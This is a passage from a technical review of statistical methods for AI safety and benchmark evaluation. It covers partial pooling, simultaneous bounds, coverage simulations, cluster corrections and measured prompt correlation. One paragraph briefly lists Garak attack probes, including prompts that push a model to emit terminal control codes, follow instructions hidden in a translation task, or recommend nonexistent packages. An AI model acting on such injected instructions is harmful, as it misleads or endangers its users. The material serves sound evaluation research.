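Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on language models in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They estimated accuracy on each topic from small samples of question sets with between 40 and more than 200 topics, then compared the estimates with accuracy on the full sets. Their estimator pulls each topic toward a prediction from a regression model instead of toward a single mean. On multiple-choice questions, its mean squared error was on average 30% lower than that of the plain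 topic averages, and its intervals were about 20% narrower. The reduction in error was smaller when topics had more questions, falling from 19% with ten questions per topic to 14% with 50.

Ten categories are enough to benefit from shrinkage. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) reports lower total error with as few as three groups and nearly the full reduction with about ten.

A posterior also gives probabilities for statements about several categories at once. With the prior above, the category with 14 harmful responses has about an 84% probability of having the highest true rate. Under the exact simultaneous bounds, eight of the ten categories could still have the highest true rate. The two results are compatible because the bounds have to be valid for any set of true rates, while the 84% also depends on the prior.

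### What it costs in the worst category

Pooling reduces the total error by accepting bias in individual categories, and the bias is largest for the most extreme ones. If a category's true rate is 14%, its pooled estimate averages 12.0% with 100 prompts and 8.4% with 20. In the online experiments, 10% to 15% of the groups had larger errors after pooling. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) describes empirical Bayes as suited to reducing the combined error over many quantities. An evaluator looking for the one dangerous category has a different aim, and Fogliato and colleagues warn against the method when readers care about only some of the groups.

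Roberto Clemente had the best start in the baseball data, with an average of 0.400, and the beta model lowered his estimate to 0.32. He batted 0.346 for the rest of the season, so the pooled estimate was closer than his early average but too low. A normal prior on the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success), fitted to the same data, lowered the estimate further, to 0.29. The shape of the prior matters most for extreme groups, because there are few similar cases to check it against.

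The strength of the prior is uncertain too. For the 18 players, Stan's 80% interval for the quantity called $\nu$ here runs from about 25 to more than 200. In the running example, the worst category's estimate would be 13.1% with a $\nu$ of 10 and 9.0% with a $\nu$ of 100. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calculates results for a set of priors and reports the range. Reporting 9.0% to 13.1% instead of a single 12.0% shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed strength of the prior.

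For a category with no harmful responses, the prior has the same effect as adding 24 harmless responses to the 100 observed, so the posterior upper limits equal the zero-event bounds for 124 prompts.

### Posterior probability and simultaneous coverage

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that hierarchical models can make the usual corrections unnecessary. Classical corrections widen each interval without moving its center. Pooling moves the centers toward each other, especially when the groups differ little, which is when false differences are most common. If the prior is right, the posterior for a category remains valid even when a reader picks that category because it had the highest score.

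This addresses the winner's curse well, but it does not give the ten separate intervals a joint probability of 95%. Given a fixed prior, the ten posteriors in the example are independent, so the posterior probability that all ten rates lie within their 95% intervals is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, the same as for unadjusted classical intervals. An evaluator who wants a joint probability of 95% still has to raise each interval's level to about 99.5%, as the table does for the upper limits.

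Even then, a 95% posterior probability means something different from 95% simultaneous coverage. Simultaneous coverage holds for any fixed set of true rates. A posterior probability describes the rates given one set of results and a prior, and its long-run guarantee is an average over evaluations whose true rates are drawn anew from that prior. For example, if a category has a true rate of 20%, its 95% posterior interval reaches 20% only if at least 16 of its 100 responses are harmful. Fewer than 16 are harmful in 13% of evaluations, so coverage for this category is about 87%. This shortfall hardly affects the average, because the prior implies that only one category in 200 has a rate this high.

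The intervals of Fogliato and colleagues also guarantee coverage on average across topics, not for each topic, and they caution that using the intervals to test hypotheses may lead to unsupported conclusions. A table of hazards can use pooled estimates as best guesses, but claiming that every category's limit holds requires the simultaneous bounds.

### HiBayES and official guidance

Two government bodies have promoted hierarchical models for AI evaluation. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute. The framework models the log-odds of a correct answer and can nest repeated answers within questions, questions within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. In the first worked example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The posterior means were 47% for coding (95% interval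 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%).

Pooling barely mattered here because each domain had so many questions. The framework is promoted mainly for small data sets, with fewer than 20 results per group, and there the prior in this example could do harm. It gives the standard deviation between domains a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which is about 2.5 percentage points near an accuracy of 50%. The two domains differ by 1.8 in log-odds. If each had only 20 questions and the standard deviation were 0.1, the model would keep less than 5% of each domain's distance from the common mean. This prior strongly favors equal scores, although Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe the HiBayES priors as non-informative.

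Luettgau and colleagues also state that their approach needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons, because one model estimates all the parameters together. As the 60% figure shows, joint estimation does not by itself ensure that separate intervals are all correct at once. Their rule for equivalence is also too generous. They count two scores as equivalent when the wider interval contains the narrower one, which can happen simply because one category has very little data.

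Keller and colleagues recommend a related method, the generalized linear mixed model, in a February 2026 report from the US agency NIST. They applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals than simple averages for accuracy on a wider population of questions, but it required extra assumptions about the data. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, average scores were about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, one about small tables and the other about logical fallacies. The models answered individual table questions more consistently, but those questions differed more from each other. NIST says no single formula suits every evaluation, and asks evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions.

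Evaluators can check whether pooling suits their data by comparing how well models with and without it predict held-out results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with five laboratory tasks, fitted models with separate and with pooled task effects, and chose a pooled one because it predicted held-out results better. This check measures average predictive accuracy, so it can favor pooling even when pooling distorts the score of one unusual category.

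### Finding clusters from the text of the prompts

Hierarchical models can also deal with correlated prompts inside a category, but most published benchmarks do not say which prompts share a scenario. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the groups from the text. A small language model turns each of the $n$ prompts into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The number of clusters $S$ is unknown and has the prior

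$$B\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(50n,\,0.01),\qquad S=\min(n,\,B+1).$$

For each value of $S$, an algorithm divides the prompts into $S$ clusters. All prompts in a cluster share one success rate, which has a uniform prior. The method gives more weight to the values of $S$ that fit the results better. The final score is the plain average of the cluster rates.

The paper calls the prior on $S$ relatively diffuse, but for 64 prompts that prior puts nearly all its probability between about 22 and 44 clusters. Of the other priors the paper tested, only particularly informative ones changed the results.

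They tested the method on four attacks from Garak, a program that scans language models for vulnerabilities. The attacks are meant to make a model print terminal control codes, repeat a word until it produces other text, follow instructions hidden in a translation task, or recommend JavaScript packages that do not exist. Each attack had between 36 and 64 prompts. Two small, older models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, answered every prompt 25 times.

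Prediction error on held-out prompts was 4% to 73% lower than with methods that ignore clusters. The data were split so that each part contained prompts from the same human-labeled groups. The result is good evidence that similar wording predicts similar outcomes, but not that the overall score became more accurate, because the true score is unknown.

The paper also finds that treating all prompts as independent overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. This calculation counts each cluster as one prompt, as if all results within it were perfectly correlated. In the running example, it would give 20 independent prompts instead of 100, a factor of 5, but with a correlation of 0.3 the design effect is only 2.2. The published factors may therefore overstate the loss of precision.

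#### One common rate within a cluster

Suppose a scenario has five phrasings and the model answers each 25 times. Two phrasings always draw a harmful response and the other three never do. A statistical model with one rate for the whole cluster treats this as 50 harmful responses in 125 independent trials, and estimates a rate of 40% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. But a claim about new phrasings rests on only five observations, so the standard error is 24 points. Llewellyn and colleagues mention allowing rates to differ within a cluster as a possible extension.

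Their intervals are also narrow because the final score averages over the clusters in the data set and leaves out the error from which clusters its makers chose. For the control-code attack on Mamba, the interval shrinks from 22–40% with the ordinary method to 24–28% with the new one, although the new method is meant to correct for having too few independent prompts. Only the ordinary interval allows for the choice of prompts, so the two measure uncertainty about different quantities. Some of the printed intervals are also hard to explain. The version with a single cluster has 1,450 responses to this attack and should have an uncertainty of about 2 points either way, but the paper gives an interval from 31% to 31%.

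#### Equal weight for each cluster

Averaging over clusters instead of prompts changes what is being estimated. Suppose the 100 prompts in one category come from five clusters. One cluster has 60 prompts and a harm rate of 20%, and the other four have ten prompts each and a rate of 5%. The average over prompts is 14%, and the average over clusters is 8%. Neither is a correction of the other, because the first is the expected harm rate for a random prompt from the set and the second is the expected rate for a random cluster.

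The choice of weights had a large effect on the control-code attack. The ordinary average success rate was 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. Equal weights gave 26% and 24% with the inferred clusters, and 20% and 23% with the human-labeled clusters, which reverses the order of the two models. Equal weights make sense if the makers wrote extra variants of some attacks for convenience. If the number of variants reflects how often an attack occurs, the ordinary average is better. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set the weights from the expected use of the system, which at least makes the choice explicit.

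### Subjects as a sample

Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, show how much the uncertainty grows when the categories themselves are treated as a sample. They ran six open models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and studied the average of the 57 subject scores. Their theory treats the subjects within each of four broad domains as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The subjects in a domain then behave like independent draws from a common but unknown distribution.

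The error of a score $Z$ then has two parts. With $\Theta$ for the unknown distribution,

$$Z-\mathrm{E}Z=\underbrace{Z-\mathrm{E}[Z\mid\Theta]}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}[Z\mid\Theta]-\mathrm{E}Z}_{\text{latent}}.$$

More questions reduce only the first part. For MMLU, a beta-binomial model applies this idea at the level of subjects. It is fitted in each domain to estimate how much the subjects' true accuracies vary.

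The table gives their 95% half-widths in percentage points. The last column is a rough check, computed as 1.96 times the standard deviation of the subject scores divided by $\sqrt{57}$.

| Model | Average subject score | Independent questions | Lin and colleagues' bound | Subjects as a simple random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 46.5% | 0.82 | 3.29 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 0.83 | 4.79 | 3.9 |
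| Gemma 3 4B | 59.5% | 0.82 | 5.20 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 0.82 | 4.01 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.5% | 0.75 | 5.26 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.4% | 0.72 | 4.70 | 3.2 |

The increase from 0.7–0.8 points to 3.3–5.3 overstates the effect somewhat, because the larger figures come from a conservative tail bound and the smaller ones from the normal approximation. Most of the increase remains when both use the normal approximation. The differences between subjects are also stable. When Lin and colleagues split each subject's questions into random halves, the two sets of subject scores had average correlations of 0.66 to 0.95 within domains. They note that this fits their model but does not prove it, and that their half-widths leave out the uncertainty in the fitted beta distributions.

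#### Why the latent term can cancel

An evaluator may want to save money by asking only $n$ of the $N$ questions, chosen at random, and using the result to estimate the score on all $N$. Let $\bar X_n$ and $\bar X_N$ be the two averages. Given $\Theta$, both have the same expected value $\mu(\Theta)$, so

$$\mathrm{E}[\bar X_n-\bar X_N\mid\Theta]=\mu(\Theta)-\mu(\Theta)=0.$$

If the benchmark happens to contain unusually easy subjects, the full score and the random subset's score rise together, and the difference between them is unaffected. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

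$$|\bar X_n-\bar X_N|\le\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{2nN}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}}.$$

For a sample of 5,000 MMLU questions, the formula limits the error to 1.54 percentage points at 95% confidence. The actual 95% error was at most 1.11 points for each of the six models. The limit is much wider for a small category. With 100 prompts, the formula places the full score only within 13.6 points of the score on a random half.

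### When hazard categories are a sample

MMLU's subjects were not chosen at random, and neither were the categories in most lists of hazards. Whether the choice of categories counts as a source of error depends on whether the claim extends beyond them. For the running example's ten categories, with equal weights and independent prompts, the 95% interval for the average harm rate is 2.8% to 5.2%. If the ten were a random sample of all possible hazards and the claim also covered the hazards not sampled, the interval would be 0.8% to 7.2%, and more prompts in the same categories would hardly narrow it.

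AILuminate's hazard categories are best treated as fixed, because a reader of its privacy grade wants to know about privacy, and differences between the categories are part of the result. Treating categories as random fits better when they represent others that the evaluation left out. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) treats nine benchmarks for AI agents as random because it studies how far differences between agents carry over to other benchmarks and tasks.

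Partial pooling can also be used with a fixed list of categories, as long as the evaluator has no reason, before seeing the results, to expect one category to be worse than another. With hazards, the evaluator often does have a reason, because developers train models much harder against some harms than others. The evaluator can then pool within groups of similar hazards, or let the prior mean depend on what is already known about each hazard. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues pool within groups for ordinary tasks, sharing information between programming languages but not between coding and law. With only ten hazards, though, each group would contain just a few categories, too few to show much about how rates vary within the group.

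## Simulation tests of interval coverage

Coverage is hard to check in a real evaluation because nobody knows the true harm rate. In a simulation, the researcher chooses that rate, generates many artificial evaluations from it and counts how often the interval contains the chosen rate. The result applies only to data of the kind generated, and a simulation cannot show whether real prompts behave that way. The estimated coverage also has sampling error. If the true coverage is 95%, the standard error of the estimate is 1.3 percentage points with 300 simulated evaluations and 0.5 points with 2,000.

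### Scores from independent prompts

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions), 80,000 in total. They then compared the normal interval, a bootstrap interval from 10,000 resamples, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior.

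At 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy in only 92.5% of datasets. Part of the shortfall comes from scores of exactly 0% or 100%, where the estimated standard error is zero and the interval collapses to a single point. With uniformly distributed accuracies, every score from 0 to $N$ correct answers is equally likely, so a share $2/(N+1)$ of the intervals collapse, and all of these miss. That share is half at three questions, 18% at ten and 2% at 100. Collapse therefore accounts for about 2 of the 7.5 percentage points of misses at 100 questions. On a real 20-question test of tool use, some normal intervals also collapsed, and others extended past 100%.

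The bootstrap was also overconfident, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal coverage even in small samples. The Bayesian interval was bound to do so, because the true accuracies were drawn from the prior it assumes. In a better test, Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from other distributions, concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals then became too wide in small samples, which is a safer error than being too narrow. Fixed accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95% gave similar results, but none of these is as extreme as a harm rate of 1%.

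Arawjo (2026) tested more extreme rates in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which presents evalstats, a free Python package that chooses a statistical method to suit the data. The simulations of yes-or-no scores used 12 true rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 datasets for each combination of rate and sample size.

| 95% interval | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items | Worst setting |
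|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap (percentile) | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Bayesian | 96.7% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 90.8% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval averaged 97.6% and never fell below 95.0%.

The last column matters most for a rare harm, because an interval can have good average coverage but poor coverage at one particular rate. Simple arithmetic reproduces the worst figures. With ten items and a true rate of 2%, 82% of samples contain no events, so the normal interval collapses to a single point at zero and its coverage is about 18%. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior covers the true rate when there are no events, but a single event moves its lower end to 2.3%, so its coverage is about 82%. An evaluator who needs only an upper bound can ignore the Bayesian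 interval's misses, because in those cases the whole interval lies above the true rate.

### Many small categories

Benchmarks are often divided into categories with few problems each. Bowyer and colleagues cite FrontierMath, which has about 300 research-level mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. The average category has about 13 problems, and a model that solves 90% of such problems would get a perfect score on all 13 about a quarter of the time.

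Simultaneous bounds make the problem worse because they depend on the far tail of the distribution, where the normal approximation is least accurate. Suppose ten categories each have 100 independent prompts and a true harm rate of 4%. Binomial probabilities give the exact coverage, so no simulation is necessary:

| Interval | One category, 95% level | One category, 99.5% level | All ten at the 99.5% level |
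|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.6% | 91.3% | 40% |
| Wilson | 93.6% | 99.3% | 93% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 96.4% | 99.8% | 98% |

The Bonferroni correction barely improves the normal interval's coverage. When a category has one harmful response or none, which happens in 8.7% of samples, the corrected interval still lies entirely below the true rate, so a safety claim based on it would understate the rate of harmful responses.

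Intervals for the difference between two categories' scores have similar problems. Bowyer and colleagues simulated two independent scores and found that the normal interval for their difference had coverage far below its nominal level in small samples. Intervals for the odds ratio based on Fisher's exact test were too wide. Bayesian intervals had coverage close to the nominal level for both the difference and the odds ratio.

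#### Simultaneous intervals in evalstats

Arawjo also tested sets of intervals that must all be correct at once, but for the differences between every pair among 3 to 20 models that answer the same items. The Bonferroni and Šidák corrections widen the Bonett–Price interval, a normal interval for paired yes-or-no results that avoids collapse by adding a few artificial observations. The max-t bounds and a joint bootstrap estimate the correlation between comparisons from the data. The table gives the share of simulated evaluations in which every interval contained the true difference, with a target of 95%.

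| Method | Average, models equal | Average, some models better | Worst setting, some models better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 97.9% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| Šidák | 98.1% | 98.1% | 92.7% |
| Joint bootstrap | 96.1% | 96.2% | 48.3% |
| Max-t | 95.4% | 86.4% | 3.3% |

Each setting had only 300 simulated evaluations, so chance alone could explain a worst result of 91% or 92% among many settings, but not 48% or 3%. The bootstrap methods failed on sparse or lopsided data, such as results from two models that disagree on few items and nearly always in the same direction.

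Arawjo recommends Šidák's correction for samples below 100, and reports that max-t bounds come closer to the target at around 200 items. This is strong evidence against max-t bounds for small categories, because comparisons on shared items are highly correlated, which should favor max-t, yet it did no better than Šidák in small samples. Separate categories with independent prompts lack this correlation, so max-t has no such advantage there.

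The apparent advantage of Šidák over Bonferroni is less convincing. Šidák's intervals were about 5% narrower on average, yet their coverage was the same or higher. If both corrections had been applied to the same interval on the same data, each Bonferroni interval would contain the corresponding Šidák interval and could not miss the true value more often. The two sets of results therefore probably differ in some other way. In theory the two corrections are almost identical, and this is a more reliable comparison than the simulation results.

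A demonstration with real responses shows the same weakness of the bootstrap. Arawjo had a small language model classify 120 support tickets with eight prompts, then repeatedly drew 20 tickets and compared all 28 pairs of prompts. With Šidák's correction applied to both methods, at least one bootstrap interval missed the difference on the full 120 tickets in about 90% of draws, compared with 0.6% for Bonett–Price intervals. But the Bonett–Price intervals were so wide that they ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws with 20 tickets. With 80 tickets, they ruled it out in 97%.

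### Clustered prompts

Bowyer and colleagues ran a second simulation in which questions came in groups, like reading questions about one passage. They drew an overall accuracy $\theta$ and a concentration $d$, then gave each group $t$ its own accuracy $\theta_t$:

$$\theta\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(0,1),\quad d\sim\mathrm{Gamma}(1,1),\quad \theta_t\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(d\theta,\,d(1-\theta)\big).$$

This is the beta-binomial model, with an intraclass correlation of $\rho=1/(1+d)$. The correlation averages 0.60 under this distribution for $d$, twice the value in the running example. The simulation is therefore a severe test of any method that ignores clusters.

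Clustered standard errors did not give correct coverage in the small datasets either. Of the methods tried, only a Bayesian interval from the clustered model reached its nominal level at every sample size. To compute it, the evaluator draws 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from the prior, weights each pair by how well it fits the group totals, and takes percentiles of the weighted values of $\theta$.

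Clustered standard errors fail partly because they are zero when a category has no observed harmful responses. In the running example, with a true harm rate of 4%, $\rho=0.3$ and 20 scenarios of five prompts, the beta-binomial model gives this outcome an 8.5% chance, compared with 1.7% for independent prompts. The interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, whatever the multiplier. With ten such categories, only 41% of evaluations avoid this outcome in every category, so simultaneous coverage cannot exceed 41%.

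The success of the Bayesian model is weaker evidence than it appears, because the data were simulated from the same model and priors that the method uses. Bowyer and colleagues also varied the distribution of overall accuracy, and the coverage of the clustered Bayesian intervals stayed close to the target. But they kept the beta distribution of group accuracies and the prior on $d$. The experiment therefore does not show how well the intervals perform if a few scenarios always lead to harmful responses and the rest almost never do, or if the correlation is usually much weaker than the prior implies.

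The comparison also did not include strong alternative methods. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available frequentist method for this kind of data, but survey statisticians use Wilson intervals with an effective sample size, and economists have developed several corrections for small numbers of clusters.

### Corrections for few clusters

With few clusters, the usual clustered standard error tends to be too small and varies a lot between samples. The simplest remedy is to multiply the variance by $S/(S-1)$, where $S$ is the number of clusters, and use the Student's $t$ multiplier introduced earlier. In the category with 14 harmful responses from seven scenarios, this raises the standard error from 5.1 to 5.3 percentage points and the margin for ten simultaneous intervals from 14.4 to 16.7 points. The interval then runs from below zero to 30.7%. Its upper limit is still below the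 36.7% from the adjusted Wilson interval because the correction widens the interval but leaves it centered on the observed score.

The jackknife instead measures how much the score changes when the evaluator removes one cluster at a time:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat p)=\frac{S-1}{S}\sum_s\big(\hat p_{(-s)}-\hat p\big)^2,\qquad \hat p_{(-s)}-\hat p=-\frac{m_s(\bar y_s-\hat p)}{n-m_s}.$$

Here $\hat p_{(-s)}$ is the score without scenario $s$, which has $m_s$ prompts and an average result of $\bar y_s$. With equal clusters, this gives the same result as applying the factor $S/(S-1)$. With unequal clusters, the denominator $n-m_s$ gives larger clusters more influence. A scenario that supplied 40 of a category's 100 prompts would contribute 2.8 times as much to the sum as it would in the usual formula, which divides by $n$.

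*Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) tested such methods on 205,566 simulated observations in 50 clusters. The cluster sizes followed the number of companies incorporated in each US state, so one cluster, Delaware, was very large. The paper concludes that studies with this structure are likely to have severe errors of inference, but that the jackknife methods are remarkably robust to the unequal sizes. Even 50 clusters may therefore not be enough for the usual formula if one is much larger than the rest.

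#### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap tests a proposed harm rate $p_0$ by giving each cluster a random sign. The evaluator subtracts $p_0$ from every result, adds up the remainders within each scenario, and computes

$$e^*=\frac1n\sum_s v_s\sum_{i\in s}(y_i-p_0),\qquad v_s=\pm1\text{ with equal probability}.$$

Each repetition divides $e^*$ by a newly calculated standard error. If the ratio from the real data is larger than nearly all of these simulated ratios, the test rejects $p_0$. The confidence interval contains all the rates the test does not reject. Recalculating the standard error each time accounts for its uncertainty, which the multiplier bootstrap described earlier leaves out.

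*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, reports that the method tends to perform worse as clusters become fewer or more unequal. It also reports that most methods declare far too many false differences when only a few clusters belong to the group of interest, as when an evaluator compares a category of three scenarios with all the others. The wild bootstrap usually finds too few differences instead, and may find almost none when the group contains a single cluster. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the method can fail even with unlimited data if cluster totals have such heavy tails that their variance is infinite. Scenarios with five prompts each cannot cause this, but a benchmark dominated by a few huge template families could come close.

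With five templates, the random signs can form only 32 patterns. Reversing every sign leaves the size of the ratio unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is $2/32$, or 6.25%. A two-sided 95% test therefore can never reject any rate, and the interval includes every possible rate. Excluding any rate takes at least six clusters for one 95% interval and at least nine for ten simultaneous ones. In a clean category, every scenario has the same total, $-5p_0$, and only two of the $2^{20}$ sign patterns give a ratio as large as the observed one. The test therefore rejects every harm rate above zero, and the interval again runs from 0% to 0%.

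### Simulated samples from real results

Arawjo also drew small random samples from real models' results on large benchmarks and treated the score on the full benchmark as the truth. The normal interval did better than in the artificial data, probably because fewer of the real scores were close to 0% or 100%. Its coverage was 84.9% for 15 items and 94.9% for 100, while Wilson's averaged 95.8%. Safety categories often have harm rates of a few percent or less, so the artificial tests at extreme rates may be the better guide for them.

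However, this design draws items one at a time, so it cannot reveal errors from clustering. Testing for those errors requires drawing whole groups, such as the questions written from one template in GSM-Symbolic or the tasks from one code repository in SWE-bench.

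## Correlation measured in real evaluation results

The running example's correlation of 0.3 between phrasings of one scenario is invented. Published measurements range from almost zero to 0.9 and above, but they often describe different quantities, and some do not describe sampling error.

### Similar results across many models

Ailem and colleagues looked for dependence between prompts by comparing which models succeeded on each one. They collected results from 8 to 14 language models on each of four benchmarks: ANLI (logical inference), HellaSwag (picking the likely continuation of a description), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries). They listed each prompt's results, one per model, and measured how similar the lists were for every pair of prompts.

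A permutation test checked whether chance could explain the similarity between prompts. It shuffled each model's results across the prompts, which kept every model's average score but broke any link between prompts. The test used three measures of similarity: Hamming (the share of models with the same result on both prompts), Jaccard (the number of models that got both right, divided by the number that got at least one right) and cosine (based on the angle between the two prompts' lists of results). The table lists the measures that were significantly higher in the real data than in the shuffled data. The last column gives the silhouette score, which is higher when prompts fall into more distinct groups.

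| Benchmark | Prompts | Average similarity | 75th percentile | 95th percentile | Silhouette, real and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 1,200 | Jaccard | Cosine | All three | 0.52, 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 1,005 | Jaccard | All three | None | 0.54, 0.24 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | Jaccard | All three | All three | 0.61, 0.29 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 1,150 | Cosine (the only measure used) | – | – | 0.25, 0.21 |

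The choice of statistic explains some of the gaps. Average Hamming similarity could not have shown an effect, because shuffling a model's results does not change how many pairs of prompts have equal results for that model.

Ailem and colleagues then gave the prompts unequal weights based on the groups, for example by keeping only the most typical prompt of each group. This moved some models by as many as five places in the ranking. They also tried 100,000 random sets of weights, which changed scores by up to 10% on the first three benchmarks and reversed the top two models on ANLI about half the time. Random weights can have these effects even when prompts are uncorrelated, because the resulting averages have a standard deviation almost exactly equal to the ordinary standard error. With 1,200 independent prompts and an accuracy of 80%, the lowest and highest of 100,000 such averages would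 be about 10 points apart.

#### Why this is not sampling error

Similar results across models do not imply correlated errors in one model's score. Suppose a benchmark's makers draw each prompt independently from a pool in which half the prompts are so easy that every model succeeds and half are so hard that every model fails. Any two easy prompts would have identical results across models, so the permutation test would find overwhelming similarity. Each model's results would still be independent draws with a 50% chance of success, and the ordinary standard error would be correct. The test detects that the same prompts are hard for every model. Sampling errors become correlated when prompts enter the benchmark together, as five phrasings of one scenario do.

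*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) provides more relevant evidence because it removes each model's general ability and each item's difficulty before correlating the results. The remaining correlation between two items averaged 0.004 on HellaSwag and 0.002 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. On HellaSwag, about 1% of pairs had a correlation above 0.20 after an adjustment, and the paper suggests shared templates or topics as the likely cause.

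However, an average over all pairs can hide serious clustering. In the running example, only 2,000 of the 499,500 pairs of prompts (0.4%) share a scenario. A correlation of 0.3 within those pairs gives an overall average of 0.001, yet the design effect is 2.2.

The wording of prompts also does not reliably predict which results are correlated. Ailem and colleagues found a significant relation between similar text and similar results only for CNN/Daily Mail. On ANLI, prompt text did not predict similar results, but people's explanations of why a model had failed, such as an inability to add numbers, did. Clustering prompts by text alone, as Llewellyn and colleagues do, could miss a shared weakness of this kind.

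### Templates and code repositories

Qiu measured sampling error directly by drawing many small evaluations from large pools of recorded results. Each evaluation had the same number of problems, but the number of sources they came from varied.

The first pool was GSM-Symbolic, which has 250 templates based on 100 GSM8K questions. Each template produces many versions of a problem. A small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempted 20 versions of each template 64 times. Every simulated evaluation used 100 problems with 16 attempts each and the same mix of difficulty levels. The table shows results for pass@1, the average share of correct attempts. The template bootstrap resamples whole templates.

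| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of score | Coverage, ordinary 95% interval | Coverage, template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the actual error more than tripled. Templates accounted for roughly three quarters of the variance between problems, so a second problem from the same template added little information. With 20 templates, using ten problems per template instead of five would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

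The second pool was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu used the public results of 129 AI systems. The median correlation between tasks from one repository was only 0.034, and about 90% of the systems had values between 0.007 and 0.073. Much of this correlation came from differences in task difficulty. After Qiu adjusted for how often other systems solved each task, the median fell to 0.012.

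Even so, drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random from all 500 raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. The full benchmark averages 42 tasks per repository, so a correlation of 0.034 gives a design effect of at least 2.4 for a claim about new repositories. This is slightly more than in the running example, where the correlation is nine times as high.

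#### Estimating the correlation from earlier results

When an evaluation has only a few sources, its own results say little about how much sources differ. Evaluators can estimate $\rho$ from a pilot study or from other systems' results instead. For clusters of equal size $m$, the standard estimate is

$$\hat\rho=\frac{B-W}{B+(m-1)W},$$

where $W$ is the average variance within clusters and $B$ is $m$ times the variance of the cluster averages. For the category whose 14 harmful responses came from seven scenarios, $B$ is 0.276 and $W$ is 0.085, which gives 0.31. Such an estimate is imprecise. With 20 scenarios of five prompts and a true value of 0.3, its standard error would be about 0.11 even for normally distributed results. Combining ten categories with the same $\rho$ would reduce this to about 0.035.

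Qiu tested whether pilot estimates predict the error in separate data. On GSM-Symbolic, the pilot used 15 of the 100 original questions, and the test used the other 85. The median estimate of $\rho$ over 20 random splits was 0.74. For ten templates with ten problems each, the simple design effect is $1+9\times0.74=7.7$, so the ordinary interval should be $\sqrt{7.7}$, or 2.77, times as wide. This correction raised the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. Coverage in the test data rose from 54% to 93%.

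The simple factor did not predict how much worse ten templates are than 100. The measured ratio was 3.52, well above 2.77, because the evaluations with 100 templates used much of a limited pool and were therefore unusually precise. The variance formula with corrections for limited pools predicted 3.49. Evaluators can use the simple factor to widen an ordinary interval, but they need the full formula to compare sampling plans.

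Pilot size also affected accuracy. With six original questions, the full formula's results ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high across most splits. With 15 to 24 questions, they ranged from 12% too low to 16% too high. The 15-question pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in one evaluation, so it would be worthwhile only if the evaluator reused the estimate.

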